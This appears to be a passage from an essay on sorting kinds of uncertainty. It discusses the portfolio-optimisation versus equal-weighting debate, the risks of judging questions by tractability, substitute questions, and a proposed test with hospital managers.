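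Defenders of optimisation blame poor results on the estimates used. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argue that short samples often produce implausible expected returns. They found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares when the estimates came from longer samples, or even from simple, plausible assumptions. Their article of the same title (2025) repeats the argument on the website of State Street, a financial firm where two of them hold senior positions. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimising.

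The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. An optimised portfolio can usually do better than equal shares and still fail to do so on some datasets and measures. Both sides also think a few years of returns are a poor basis for estimating expected returns. DeMiguel and colleagues wrote that they were using equal shares as a benchmark, not recommending them. Popular accounts have been less careful. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes one in which investors with fifty funds should wait until the year 2500 before turning to optimisation, and warns that the academic sources are messier. The two sides still dispute how often investors have better inputs for the calculation than recent averages.

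Knight's distinction would not have helped these investors much. Someone with three assets and someone with fifty both have to infer the odds from past returns. If the market is stable, both are at level 3 on Lo and Mueller's scale, where enough data will remove the uncertainty. But the investor with fifty assets needs 500 years of data, and no market stays the same for that long. The ratio of assets to months of data distinguishes the two investors, and they can calculate it before risking any money. This is good evidence that a method has to suit the data available. It is weaker evidence for the six questions as a whole, because it concerns only one of them and one kind of problem.

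### How the sorting can mislead

Judgements about tractability go out of date. Simon wrote in 1973 that even the best chess programs had modest ability, but today's programs beat every human player. The hospital manager might have to sort the questions again every week, which is a nuisance, though labels for uncertainty also go out of date. It helps to write down which data and tools each judgement depended on.

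A more serious worry is that researchers will concentrate on whatever is easy to study. Weaver thought science had so far solved many relatively easy problems and left the hard ones for later. Bostrom and Cirkovic kept intractable dangers in their book to avoid this neglect. One reply is that the value of information depends on the stakes. A study with a 90% chance of saving $1 million is worth $0.9 million, while one with a 1% chance of saving $1 billion is worth $10 million. But the 1% will often be a guess, and a funder who prefers well-supported numbers may still choose the first study. People should use tractability to choose a method, not to judge how much a question matters, but none of the six questions ensures that they do.

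People can also replace a hard question with an easier one that has a different answer. Chess programs are designed to do this. They can't work out the best move, so they look for the one that scores highest on an approximate measure. The hospital manager could do it by accident. The two-week forecast covers patients and beds, but beds are useless without nurses, and many of the nurses may be ill. Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world, and there is no general rule for choosing a substitute question either. The manager can at least remember that the original question was whether the hospital will cope, and check now and then that the number of beds is still what limits it.

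Warning labels may do some good that a list of questions would not. A manager who writes "unknown unknowns" at the bottom of a budget may be more inclined to keep a reserve. According to Fox and Ulkumen (2011), when people regard uncertainty as epistemic, they think about a single case and ask how confident they are in what they know. When they regard it as aleatory, they think about a class of possible outcomes and how often each occurs. If so, calling a new restaurant's survival partly a matter of chance might lead its owners to ask how many new restaurants close within five years, instead of relying on their own confidence. This effect is only a conjecture, but researchers could test it.

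Lo and Mueller also see some value in admitting ignorance. They accept that there may be little else to do for many cells of their checklist, but think that filling it in can raise questions people would otherwise miss. A warning by itself doesn't tell anyone what to do next, and defence contractors had an interest in using the term "unknown unknowns" to excuse bids that were too low. The hospital manager could use both approaches, by marking later variants as an unknown unknown and arranging for extra beds anyway.

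None of the work discussed above compared the two ways of sorting directly. DeMiguel and colleagues compared investment rules, and Unwin and colleagues compared different sets of labels on the same weld. Researchers could run a direct test by giving two groups of hospital managers the early data from several past epidemics, with the names and dates removed. One group would classify the uncertainty with a full scheme such as Walker and colleagues' matrix, and the other would work through the six questions. Researchers could then compare the number of beds each group prepared with the number hospitals had needed. The test should include a third group that spends the same amount of time on the plan without either exercise, because either one might help just by making people think for longer.
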